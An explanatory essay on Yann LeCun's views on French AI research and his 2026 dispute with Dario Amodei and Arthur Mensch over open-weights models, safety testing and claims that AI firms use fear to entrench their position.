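Paris hosted an international AI summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Radio France (2025) announced a day of programmes about AI on France Inter to coincide with it. The official purpose was to strengthen international action on AI in the public interest. The French newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, said the summit looked more like a vast promotion of France, and cited President Emmanuel Macron's interview on France 2 the evening before it opened, in which he announced an investment plan. The searches found no remark by LeCun about the summit.

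They also found no dated statement by him on how France trains, pays or keeps its researchers. His own career, spent mostly with American employers, is an example of the brain drain that worries French governments. But Meta's Paris laboratory gave researchers a reason to stay. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, worked there before starting the company with Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind.

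LeCun said he chose Paris for AMI Labs because he wanted to work outside Silicon Valley, which he called "complètement hypnotisée" (completely hypnotised) by current generative models. He was speaking at AI-Pulse, a Paris conference, in late 2025, according to the website Aruco. Meta would be a partner but not an investor. His reason for choosing Paris is mainly a complaint about Silicon Valley. It implies that he expected to find good researchers in Paris, but it isn't evidence of how well French universities or public laboratories treat them.

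His advice to countries other than the United States and China follows from the same view of the technology. He told the UN that many of them feel they have lost the AI race. He thinks this may be true for large language models, which need enormous amounts of computing power and memory. But he says systems that can deal with the physical world will bring another revolution, which is "up for grabs". AMI Labs would benefit if governments believed him. The advice is also risky, because language models have kept improving and a country without good ones could fall behind while it waits. LeCun partly addresses that risk with Tapestry, a language-model project.

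### The dispute with Dario Amodei

On 22 November 2026, LeCun replied on X to an old video of Amodei testifying to the US Congress. He accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and of doing so to stay in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and claimed that Amodei had left OpenAI in late 2020 because he would not have control there. Faisal (2026) quotes the post in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

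The video came from a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Amodei told the senators that a company controlling its own model can monitor how people use it, withdraw a user's access and change what the model is willing to do. He said that whoever releases a model openly loses control of it, and that this could lead to a very dangerous place. His warning was not in itself a request to outlaw open release.

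LeCun traces the habit back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research. OpenAI first released only a smaller version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. Researchers at Cornell University later rated the credibility of the model's writing. A half-size version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full one 6.91, so holding back the full model once the half-size one was public probably achieved very little. The episode is a fair reason to be sceptical of such warnings, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

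Amodei had already answered the main charge in his July statement, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on business use would not stop criminals or a hostile army, he argued, although it would protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted three other measures:

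- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China;
- action against large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

LeCun is therefore wrong if he means that Amodei publicly seeks to make all open models illegal. But mandatory testing could have a similar effect on the strongest ones. Suppose one developer submits a closed model and another submits an equally capable open one. The closed model's developer can point to its filters and monitoring, while the open model's developer has to assume that users will remove any safeguards it adds. If the test counts safeguards, the closed model could pass and the open one fail. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and mentions research on training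 methods that could make open models safer. How many open models could still be released would depend on where governments set the threshold and what counts as passing.

Mensch had made a charge similar to LeCun's five months earlier. On 5 June 2026, franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle, suggère à ses rivaux* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a worldwide system through which AI companies could agree to slow down or pause without fear of a rival getting ahead. Five days later, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported Mensch's complaint about "le marketing de la peur", the marketing of fear. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up. A pause would help the leading companies if it kept everyone at their current level, but it would also stop them from selling better models, so it isn't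 an obvious way to make money.

In these two articles, franceinfo covered the dispute with Mensch as the French critic. He and LeCun agree about the motive, but Mensch has a more direct interest in the outcome because Mistral competes with the companies he accused.

Companies on every side of this debate have commercial interests. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it could give models away without much harm to its main business while weakening rivals that charged for theirs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined the head of Spotify in urging the EU not to limit open-source AI. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and could gain from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet, or from limits on Chinese chips and distillation. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*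 that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

Amodei rejects the accusation about marketing. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in August 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world. He also opposed a ban that would have helped Anthropic, which counts in his favour, although his other proposals might help the company too.

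LeCun's support for open models seems to be his own conviction rather than a repetition of his employer's position. Before Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its leaders debated every week whether to make it open, and he and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, argued strongly for release until Zuckerberg agreed. He also tried to interest Meta's leaders in the idea behind Tapestry, without success. He has continued to defend open models since leaving the company, even as Meta has moved away from them.
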